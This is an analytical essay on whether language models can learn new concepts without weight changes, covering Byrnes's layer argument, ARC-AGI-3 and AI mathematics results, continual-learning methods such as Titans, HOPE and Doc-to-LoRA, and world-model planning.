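Some researchers train transformers on the learning histories of other programs and say that the transformers learn how to learn. When a commenter cited one such paper, Byrnes asked for a test in which the training data stops before the original program gets good, to see whether the transformer surpasses it. A transformer that only reaches the original program's final level faster may have learned the game but nothing about learning, like someone who beats a video-game boss in two tries after watching a friend take 20. The commenter conceded that they had misread the graph they were relying on. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing between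 slot machines over 50 steps, and it kept learning correctly up to the 100th. This goes beyond the training examples, but the task only requires keeping a few running averages.

### A model that has never seen a matrix

To illustrate this limit, Byrnes proposes training a language model from scratch on data that excludes linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and everything that depends on it. The model would then be given linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked tricky questions that the books don't answer, to test whether it can extend the subject. He strongly predicts that it would fail.

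His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. Take the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the vector v = (1, 1). Multiplying them gives

Mv = (2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 1 × 1 + 2 × 1) = (3, 3) = 3v

The matrix M has stretched v without turning it, which makes v one of its eigenvectors. To understand a textbook sentence about eigenvectors, a reader first needs to know what a vector is, then how a matrix multiplies one, and then what is special about this result.

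A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of a new concept. Each token goes through the layers in order, and one trip through all of them, called a forward pass, produces the next token. At each layer, the model can use what it computed for earlier tokens at lower layers, but not at that layer or above. If it only makes sense of matrix multiplication at layer 7, it can't use that understanding at layer 4 for any later token. It can't make sense of eigenvectors, which depend on matrix multiplication, until at least layer 8, and anything that depends on eigenvectors has to come later. The model can process many tokens in parallel, but within one pass, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than the number of layers.

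Because its weights haven't changed, the model begins the next pass with no better grasp of the material. Byrnes writes that it looks at the textbook and its own notes "with fresh eyes" every time. A human student changes as she reads, so by the fifth week she can understand her notes and a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first. If she could send those notes back to herself in the first week, they would help about as much as another unread textbook.

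Byrnes also has some indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data. Models do worst in large private codebases whose parts interact in ways nobody has described on the internet. People doing very original work say models fall back on familiar ideas, as Karpathy found in 2025. These observations fit Byrnes's view, but they fit equally well with the milder view that models learn new concepts from context slowly and badly.

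Byrnes wrote that nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment. One way would be to train a model only on text from before mathematicians invented matrices in the 1850s, but far less text survives from that period. According to the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 10 billion tokens would have a loss of about 2.34, compared with about 1.94 for Chinchilla. If such a model failed at linear algebra, it might be because the model was weak in general. Developers could instead filter modern text, but they would have to remove much of physics, statistics and machine learning, and anything they missed could reveal the subject to the model.

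An easier test would use invented subjects whose definitions build on each other in chains of different lengths. If Byrnes is right about the layers, a model should handle short chains but fail on long ones, and a model with more layers should handle longer chains. The milder explanation predicts no such pattern, so the test would also help distinguish the two explanations.

### Carrying results back to the first layer

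The commenter who pressed Byrnes hardest agreed that a single pass is limited and that current models would fail the linear-algebra test. But each token a model writes is computed from its last layer and fed back into its first, which continues the chain of dependent steps. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens goes through a million layers in sequence. Reasoning models work largely by exploiting this extra sequential computation.

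On this view, the model could learn a subject one concept at a time. It works out a concept in its late layers and writes an explanation in terms it already understands. On later passes, its early layers process the explanation and quickly form a representation of the concept. The network stores these activations in the KV cache and can use them when processing later tokens. The commenter saw little difference in principle between changing a weight and changing a stored activation, since both alter what the network computes next. Once the early layers can supply the concept, the later layers can work on the next one.

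A good explanation can shorten the chain of prerequisites. Someone who has never multiplied a matrix can still understand that stretching a rubber sheet sideways leaves some directions unturned, and that these are the eigenvectors. Pretraining might not teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, but reinforcement learning could. If a task is long enough that the model has to learn something to succeed, training will reward it for finding useful analogies, trying several explanations, and noticing when a passage hasn't made sense. The commenter expected this to be messy and extremely inefficient, but pointed out that people developed linear algebra inefficiently too.

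Byrnes replied that a model's notes are just more tokens, like the textbook, which already contains careful explanations. The scheme would work only if some text could make eigenvectors understandable in a single pass to a model that had never seen any linear algebra, and he doesn't think such text exists. Another reader pointed out that each written token carries at most about 16 bits back to the model, given a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. The stored activations keep more information, but only the model's deeper layers can read the activations from deeper layers.

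The two sides therefore agree about how a transformer works. They disagree about whether text can repeatedly make new concepts available to the early layers, for a subject as deep as linear algebra. The commenter still found this plausible for a near-future model, though slightly less so than at the start of the exchange. The answer depends on how many layers a model needs to absorb a well-explained concept. A 100-layer model can stack 20 new concepts in one pass if each needs five layers, but only two if each needs 50. Byrnes's argument requires the number of layers per concept to be large, and we can't determine that number from the transformer's design.

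Byrnes and the commenter also disagree about how much it matters whether AI can master new concepts. The commenter thinks AI could automate AI research without mastering anything as far from its training as linear algebra would be in the experiment, because statistics and machine learning are already well developed. Most jobs also rely on established concepts. A new restaurant manager has a lot to learn, but few of the concepts are new to the world. Byrnes has a harder test in mind, in which AIs sealed in a box have to build new sciences by themselves, but a model could fail that test and still do nearly all the work people do.

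One reader worried that ten years ago, the same argument would have ruled out programming tasks that take a person eight hours, since those involve some learning. Byrnes answered that a language model doesn't need to learn anything for them. He said that someone who had read 2 billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years of reading day and night, could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. His answer is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to refute, because he can describe almost any success as recombination afterwards. Tests that fix in advance what the model has to learn would provide better evidence.

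### Games without instructions

The third version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, comes close to such a test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win, so it has to find out by playing. The score compares how many actions the agent uses on each level with how many first-time human players use. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

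Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, but nine months later one had a perfect score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports the September result with ARC Prize's own harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) compares this with the result from OpenAI's harness. The December scores are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

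| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best language model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games | 13.33% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol with the Schema harness, on the public games | 95.35% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra with ARC Prize's harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs, winner of the open competition | 72.56% |
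| December | GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter from its provider | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, shows how a harness can make so much difference without changing the model's weights. It has the model write the rules of the game as a computer program, test the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. The 95.35% score is slightly inflated, because the harness used more reasoning to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, but that can't explain a rise from 13%.

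A frozen model with good tools can therefore work out unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as a person can. This is evidence against the idea that such models only repeat what they have seen. It is weaker evidence that they could learn linear algebra, because a game has a handful of rules and uses notions such as objects, movement and goals that are already familiar from training. Writing the rules as a program also achieves some of what Byrnes thinks only changing the weights can achieve. The computer can run the program, so the model doesn't have to grasp all the rules again on every pass. Notes in ordinary English don't have that advantage, and many subjects are hard to turn into a program.

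### New theorems from old concepts

Mathematics is a harder test of originality, and AI has transformed it since the middle of 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. AI isn't succeeding just by finding counterexamples, which a machine might do by clever search. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

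A new theorem doesn't have to contain a new concept, though. The clearest case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released on October 6. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that none of them lie in a strip to one side of that line. Human experts have analyzed the proof in detail, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed no new concepts, contrary to what mathematicians had long expected. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

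Roman Sauer had a similar experience. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding a favorite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he was stunned. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to do many new things with them once they understand them.

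These reactions are consistent if we distinguish new ideas from new concepts. Using a known tool where nobody had thought to use it is a new idea, sometimes a brilliant one, but the tool was already in the training data. The October results are strong evidence that models can achieve much more by recombining known tools than most people thought. They don't show a model inventing a concept and building a theory on it. Most human proofs don't do that either, so not finding it in a few hundred AI proofs is only weak evidence that models can't do it.

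*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each October result took about three hours of computing on average, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Three hours is too short to test whether a language model could absorb a new concept and keep building on it for months, which Byrnes doubts.

Two later results concern linear algebra. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n²·²⁵ arithmetic operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that in December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the problem. In two or more dimensions, every matrix of complex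 numbers has an eigenvector, so it maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether something similar must hold in infinitely many dimensions, and Claude's counterexample shows that it needn't. Either proof would make a person famous, but matrices appeared countless times in the models' training data, so neither result comes close to the experiment Byrnes has in mind.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most interesting case and the hardest to interpret. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 after working with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that it also covers a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library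 certified it within a day, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Alpöge's attempt at a version for people passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

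At ten tokens a line, the proof would fill GPT-6 Astra's context window about 160 times. No model could have had the whole proof in context at once, so much of it must rest on earlier results that the model used without rereading their proofs. This is safe because a statement checked by Lean is true whether or not anyone still understands why. As with the ARC games, the model relies partly on an outside program. The proof may contain new definitions that thousands of later steps rely on, which would be the kind of sustained building Byrnes doubts, or it may be an enormous calculation with familiar tools. Until mathematicians have worked through the proof, it can't be evidence for either side.

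Some critics think this lack of understanding makes the achievement hollow. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its true product. They may be right about what mathematics is for. But a proof that people can't follow may or may not contain new concepts, so their complaint isn't evidence about whether models can master them.

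A skeptic in an earlier online discussion suggested that a better sign would be mathematicians using concepts from models' reasoning to build further theory. It would then be hard to maintain that models only rearrange what they were given. Aaronson expects something like this to happen with the ideas in the October papers, and it should be visible within a few years.

### When the weights do change

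Even if Byrnes is right about frozen networks, his argument doesn't apply to a system that keeps training, as he acknowledges. If developers repeatedly trained a model on its own best results, he would count that as real continual learning, because code would be changing the weights. He also believes that a closed group of language models couldn't use this method to invent useful concepts and absorb them, but his argument about layers doesn't establish that. When a commenter cited a new AI mathematics system as a reason to think it might work, Byrnes objected that the system relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker. He then left the argument there, writing that time would tell.

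Another reader had long agreed that learning in context wouldn't be enough, but said reasoning from this view had made their predictions worse. They now leaned slightly towards betting that occasional fine-tuning, perhaps on a model's own reasoning, would be enough.

Companies already do a slow version of this whenever they train a new model on more recent text. Even if no frozen model could learn a concept from a textbook in its context, the next model can learn it some months later by training on the textbook and whatever people and earlier models have written about the concept. If that works for concepts the models came up with themselves, fixed weights limit how fast language models can build new sciences but not how far they can get.

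## Adding continual learning and planning to language models

Retraining a model every few months is too slow for much ordinary work. An employee who learns on Monday that a customer hates phone calls should still know it on Tuesday. Byrnes and Sutton say language-model systems lack this ability. Developers are trying to add it by storing what a system learns either in text or in the model's weights. World models, which an agent could use for planning, are a separate line of research and further from use in a language-model product.

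### Notes and memory files

The simplest method keeps the model's weights fixed. After a task, the agent writes a note such as "use the staging database for tests, because the default one is empty", and the harness gives the note back to the agent before the next task. If there are many notes, the harness searches for those that seem relevant. People can read the notes and delete the wrong ones, and thousands of copies of the agent can share them.

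An agent can also save programs. SICA, a coding agent from 2025, edited its own harness code and raised its score on a sample of SWE-bench problems from 17% to 53%.

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that no context window can hold an unlimited number of notes. But an agent that writes short notes, totaling 500 tokens a day, would need more than eight years of working days to fill GPT-6 Astra's. A bigger problem than space, as Byrnes argues, is that notes can't replace years of practice. Notes also don't help if the harness fails to retrieve them or the model misapplies them.

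### Fine-tuning on experience

A model's weights can store skills that are hard to put into words. A developer can collect records of an agent's work, keep those in which the agent did well or people corrected it, and train the model on them. If the training succeeds, the model does the job better without any notes.

The best-known failure is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training, which Sutton hopes to solve. The same weights serve many tasks, and each training step changes them to reduce the error on new data, regardless of the effect on what the model learned before. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta taught a model new facts and then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights. When they updated only the few memory slots that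 the new facts activated most, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts about equally well.

Mixing old examples into the new training data also reduces forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has become much less serious because large, pretrained models forget less than small ones. Language models already go through pretraining, midtraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and this wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. This is a good argument, but developers choose the data for those stages and can test the result before releasing it. A model that trained every night on one customer's work would have to train on whatever work was done that day.

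According to the essay, language models are weakest at learning that builds on itself. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may also improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks but still can't reliably learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that training would suggest.

Fine-tuning can also make errors hard to remove. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a company's test suite is unreliable. Engineers can delete that conclusion if it is in a file, but if training has put it into the weights, they may have to restore an older version of the model and lose everything useful it has learned since.

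### Weights that change while the model reads

In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights as it processes its input. The basic update is the same as in ordinary training:

W′ = W − η∇ℓ(W)

Here W is the current weights, ℓ is the error on the text the model has just read, and the gradient ∇ℓ(W) is the direction of change in the weights that would increase that error fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, W = 1, and predicts a number y by multiplying x by W. If it reads x = 2 and y = 6, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.05, the new weight is 1.8 and the error on the same example drops to 5.76.

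Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a transformer a small extra network to serve as its memory. The three Google researchers treat a large gradient as a sign of surprise, so unexpected text changes the memory more. With the letters changed slightly, the update is

S′ = cS − η∇ℓ(M)

M′ = (1 − f)M + S′

M is the memory's weights. S carries part of the previous step forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprise. The fraction f makes old contents fade. The model computes new values of c, η and f as it processes text. With 760 million weights, the best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on eight language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a similar transformer.

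Google hadn't published the code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version for *Titans Revisited*. The memory helped when it was trained together with the rest of the network. When they froze the rest and trained only the memory on new articles, accuracy hardly changed over 50 rounds of training and then slowly got worse. They suspect that the frozen part kept encoding text in a way that no longer suited the changing memory. Their models guessed only about 5% of missing words correctly to begin with, so this is weak evidence against Titans, but it suggests that developers can't simply attach a learning memory to a finished model.

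Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, updated part of the main network instead. (Some of them work at the Astera Institute, as Byrnes does.) Their model's attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a training step on those tokens, changing weights in the last quarter of its layers. A second set of weights in those layers stays fixed to preserve what the model had already learned.

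They also changed how the model trains before release. The model updates its weights as it reads each training text, just as it would in use, and an outer training process adjusts the starting weights to reduce the error after those updates. With 3 billion weights, the model predicted the text of books slightly better than a transformer that could look at all 128,000 tokens, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at that length.

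It did very badly at remembering details. In one test, Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a long text and asked for it at the end.

| Length of text, in tokens | Share the model can still look at | Passkeys found with test-time training | Passkeys found with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
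| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 99% |

The success rate is almost exactly the chance that the passkey is in the last 8,000 tokens, so the weight updates seem to have stored practically none of the passkeys. Tandon and colleagues compare this to remembering the ideas in a lecture but not the lecturer's first word. The comparison is only partly fair, because a person who knew that a number mattered would try to remember it. The weights also reset for each new document, so the model loses what it learned from one book when it starts the next.

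Better recall seems possible. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a version of test-time training that still found over 90% of passkeys in texts eight times as long as those used in training, though the paper's largest model has only 1.3 billion weights. The computation required is another obstacle. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that updating all the weights once on a 100,000-token context takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens.

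### Memories that change at different speeds

After release, a normal transformer's attention takes in each new token immediately, but its weights never change. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare it to a patient with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. Their model, HOPE, adds blocks that update at intervals between these two extremes. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but soon forget. Slower blocks keep information longer and can restore some of what the faster ones have lost.

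Developers can apply this idea to existing models. The Google team converted Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights by making different blocks update at different speeds, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In the most relevant test, a model studied two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then had to translate both into English. An ordinary model relying on in-context learning did far worse than when it studied each language separately. HOPE with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as that model had when studying them separately. This is evidence that learning at several speeds reduces forgetting, but two languages are far less to learn than years in a job would require.

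Behrouz and colleagues also trained versions of HOPE from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights. The largest averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a similar transformer. But when the models had to find the right item among many labeled ones in a 16,000-token text, HOPE without full attention succeeded 14.8% of the time and a transformer 61.4%. Restoring full attention raised HOPE's score to 60.8%.

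HOPE also identified with 100% accuracy whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones, which the transformer couldn't do. This fits Byrnes's claim that a network can carry out longer chains of dependent steps if something in it changes at each step. A recurrent network of a type invented in the 1990s also got 100%, so the result isn't evidence of a new kind of intelligence.

### Turning a document into a weight change

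The Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to avoid training a model separately on each document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) starts from context distillation, in which a model answers questions with a document in its context and a copy without the document learns to give the same answers. This puts the document's contents into the copy's weights, but it can take minutes per document.

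Doc-to-LoRA trains a second network to predict the weight change that this process would produce. The second network processes the document once and outputs two thin matrices, A and B, for each layer it changes:

W′ = W + αBA

The number α sets the strength of the change. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain only 16,000 numbers. The original weights stay as they were, so removing BA undoes the change completely.

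Doc-to-LoRA does impressively well on short passages. With a base model of 2 billion weights, it reached 82.5% of the model's normal score, meaning the score with the passage in the prompt. On a sample of 100 of these questions, it took about a tenth of a second per passage and reached 87%, while distillation with 100 practice questions took over ten minutes and reached 65%. Results on long documents varied widely, from about 85% of the normal score on one test to 54% and 48% on two others. With Mistral-7B as the base model, no method of storing long documents in the weights scored much better than the model did without the document, and Charakorn and colleagues don't know why.

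Storing a document can also make the model worse at answering unrelated questions. When the researchers stored the sentence "You are a useful assistant" instead of the relevant passage, the model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the same sentence was in its context. They think this happened because every question in the second network's training was about the stored text. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this.

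Storing many documents is harder. The method splits a long text into chunks of 8,000 tokens, and each chunk adds 8 columns to B and 8 rows to A. A million tokens would need 125 chunks, giving B 1,000 columns and A 1,000 rows. Together, A and B would then contain twice as many numbers as the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix they modify. The method would need a way to combine and compress the separate memories, as people seem to do during sleep.

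### Planning with a learned world model

Language models already plan in words, and on ARC-AGI-3 one planned by writing a game's rules as a program. This method works less well when nobody can write the rules down, as when a hand picks up a wet cup, but a world model can learn such rules from examples.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a test of the approach LeCun favors. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict them. An encoder turns each image into numbers describing it, and the network predicts the numbers for the hidden part instead of its pixels, so it doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree. The researchers then trained a version on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a robot arm's movements change the scene.

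To plan, the robot gets a picture of the goal. For each possible movement a, the system calculates

D(a) = |P(z, a) − g|

where z describes the present scene, P(z, a) is the predicted description after the movement, and g describes the goal. It tries many movements, looks for the one with the smallest D, carries it out and looks again. In two laboratories where it hadn't trained, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed cups and boxes in 65% to 80% of attempts. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. Breaking a long task into stages is much of what planning involves, so this leaves out a hard part.

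Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system from September 2025, handles much longer tasks but only in the video game Minecraft. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict the next images after each mouse movement or key press. The agent first imitated the human players, then practiced by reinforcement learning entirely inside the predicted game. It found a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 actions, in 0.7% of hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and a stone pickaxe in over 90%.

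Dreamer 4 uses its world model mostly for training before the game starts. When it plays, it relies on what it learned in training and doesn't search through possible futures before each move. If the world model predicts the game incorrectly, the agent may learn a trick that works only in the world model's simulation. It can't correct that mistake from recordings of other people's play, but an agent that kept playing the real game could.

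Google DeepMind's Genie 3 covers many more kinds of scene. A user describes a world in words, and Genie 3 generates it as video, frame by frame, in response to the user's controls. It doesn't choose actions, so an agent would use it to practice. It retains places for only about a minute after they leave view, and an agent couldn't yet use its short-lived worlds to rehearse a week of office work.

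Meta's researchers also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, which could then answer questions about videos. This improved the language model's perception but did not give it the robot's method of planning. In a more ambitious combination, a language model would divide a task into stages and a world model would work out the movements for each one.

### What the companies have released

Commercial agents commonly use notes, long contexts and searchable files, but weights that change after release are much rarer. As far as their public documents show, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell general-purpose models whose weights stay fixed between releases. Google's researchers developed Titans and HOPE, but Gemini may not use them, and Hassabis still listed continual learning among the missing breakthroughs in January 2026.

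Among the known commercial examples, the coding company Cursor has taken continual learning furthest. It trains its Composer agent on how real users respond to the agent's work, and can release updated weights as often as every five hours. Every user gets the same new version, as with Cursor's autocomplete model.

The research models are also small. The largest version of HOPE has 8 billion weights, while K2-Horizon's largest model has nearly 50 times as many. Larger models tend to forget less, so the methods might work better in them, but updating separate weights for each of millions of customers would be expensive. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that such practical limits, more than any basic flaw, may explain why companies haven't combined these methods. The cost of the updates should fall as smaller models become able to do the same work.

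The world models released to the public have mainly been for exploring. Google gave some paying subscribers access to Genie 3 in January 2026, with a limit of 60 seconds per world.

### Whether a model would learn its own mistakes

Some people expect occasional fine-tuning to be enough for continual learning, but Byrnes thinks that a language model that keeps training on its own conclusions will learn its mistakes too, and build further mistakes on them. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether notes, retrieval and distillation together might be enough, or whether developers might have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in context and what it keeps in its weights. HOPE is an early attempt to remove that boundary.

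Much depends on how well the system can check what it learns. Suppose an agent draws 100 lessons from its work and 20 are wrong. A test that rejects 18 of the wrong ones and keeps all the good ones leaves 2 errors among 82 lessons, or about 2%. If the agent judges the lessons itself and rejects only half of the wrong ones, 10 of the remaining 90 are wrong, or about 11%, and it then uses all 90, including the wrong ones, to judge the next hundred.

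Proof checkers and software tests are the first kind of check, so models can train on their own mathematics and code without drifting into nonsense. Most office work has no such check. Epoch's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work supports Byrnes, because a model with that bias would approve many of its own errors. Cursor's users provide an outside check, though they may accept code whose faults appear only months later.

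The experiments on forgetting don't settle this, because they measured how much HOPE, Doc-to-LoRA and Lin's model retained from material that people had chosen. None of these systems had to decide what was true, store it and rely on it for months. A better test would keep an agent in one job for a year, let it choose what to learn, and compare it with a copy that was reset every week. If Byrnes is right, the agent's advantage over the copy should shrink or reverse as its errors accumulate.

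People also learn false things and build on them. Doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, and stopped only after they began to count how many recovered. A language model trained on measured results like these would be partly protected against its own errors, but someone would have to collect the results, which in many jobs take months or years to arrive.

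## Whether the two kinds of AGI can be told apart

A language model that kept learning from its own work and planned with a learned world model would have features of both kinds of AGI. If it became the first AGI, people could agree on every detail of how it worked and still disagree about which kind had arrived first.

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes divided the algorithms that might lead to "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world, into six categories labeled A to F. A and B are large language models, and new algorithms matter least in A. C is much broader, and D and E are broader still. D and E seem to differ in whether the system uses deep neural networks. Byrnes notes that the brain's networks aren't "deep" in the engineers' sense.

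He gave no percentages, but he thought E was the most likely and suspected that no other full-time researcher on existential risk from AI agreed with him about it. He put pretty low weight on A and B, mainly for theoretical reasons, and on C too, though he was nervous about ruling out so many possibilities that had never occurred to him. He gave F negligible weight.

These categories don't match the two kinds of AGI. Byrnes works on the safety of AGI that uses model-based reinforcement learning, and he wrote that it could fall in C, D or E. He didn't think it mattered much which one, because the safety problems would be about the same. So the AGI he worries about could be a deep neural network, like today's language models.

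### Five criteria and four systems

People who separate the two kinds of AGI usually rely on one or more of these questions:

- Does most of the system's competence come from human text or from its own experience?
- Do its weights change while people are using it?
- How central are reward and planning?
- How much data does it need?
- Did its design come from neuroscience?

The table applies them to four systems. The language model with test-time updates is the one Tandon and colleagues built, and the planning agent is the robot that uses V-JEPA 2.

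| Criterion | 2026 frontier agent trained with RLVR | Language model with test-time weight updates | AlphaZero | JEPA-based planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of most competence | Human text, plus a disputed share from practice | Human text | Its own games | Recorded video, including robot recordings |
| Weights change during use | No | Yes, but they reset for each document | No | No |
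| Reward and planning | Reward in later training; plans mostly in words | Neither is central | Both are central | Planning is central, without reward |
| Data needed | Trillions of tokens | Far more text than a person reads | Tens of millions of games for each board game | Over a million hours of video |
| Design from neuroscience | Very little | Very little | Partly | Loosely |

AlphaZero is Byrnes's favorite comparison for brain-like AGI, but its weights stayed fixed once training ended. If the criterion is whether weights keep changing after training, AlphaZero belongs with ordinary language models, while a language model with test-time updates belongs with the brain. The robot is hard to classify even by the source of its competence, because it learned mostly from video that people had recorded, which is neither text nor its own experience.

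None of the four learns from as little data as a person. Someone reading five tokens a second for 16 hours a day would need about 140,000 years to read the 15.1 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's main pretraining stage. The robot's video would fill about 170 years of waking life. Learning from experience doesn't guarantee data efficiency. Transformer gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which have driven more than 200 million miles, or hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, plus billions of virtual miles.

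Neuroscience is the least useful criterion. James Manyika calls LeCun's convolutional networks biologically inspired in the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). These networks detect the same small patterns all over an image. AlphaZero uses one to read a Go board, but that doesn't make it a copy of the brain. Temporal-difference learning resembles what dopamine neurons do but didn't come from studying them, so an algorithm's origin is weak evidence of whether it works as the brain does.

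A loose resemblance to the brain isn't enough to tell the two kinds of AGI apart. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, much like a neural network, and a mostly hardwired part that sets goals and rewards. A language model and the separate network that scores its answers roughly fit the same description.

### How much of a skill comes from human text

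The source of a system's competence is the most promising criterion, but using it requires measuring that source. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says that when a language model produces an output as part of a skillful plan, 99% of the reason is that a person would produce the same thing in similar circumstances, and 1% is later training. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for a model's chance of solving a difficult mathematics problem. In the last column, one bit means that the chance doubled.

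| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. But a mathematician who wants a proof would care about the success rate, and RLVR supplies 29 of those 30 percentage points. Many of pretraining's bits go towards writing grammatical sentences and valid notation. If the proof were ten times as long, so that a model with random weights had a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ chance of producing it, pretraining's share would rise to 99.5% without the model being any better at mathematics.

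Neither calculation is wrong, so the main source of competence depends on which measure we choose. Byrnes's other reason for crediting pretraining is that later training seems to change the weights much less. He thinks RLVR uses most of its computation to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates. He allows that this may stop being true if companies scale RLVR up enough. A reader of his essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence about pretraining may soon be out of date.

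### The case that the division is misleading

Scott Alexander prefers to think of AI methods as a family tree. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists the main discoveries on the way to today's models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer and the language model in 2017
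- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason at length before answering in 2024

Today's chatbots all share a recent ancestor on this tree, and Alexander asks which ancestor they will share with AGI. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one. He thinks it will probably also use deep learning, which he considers a reasonable way to reproduce something like the brain's learning on computer hardware. LeCun's AGI might then branch off after 2010, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander mainly argues that a new paradigm might not take long to arrive.

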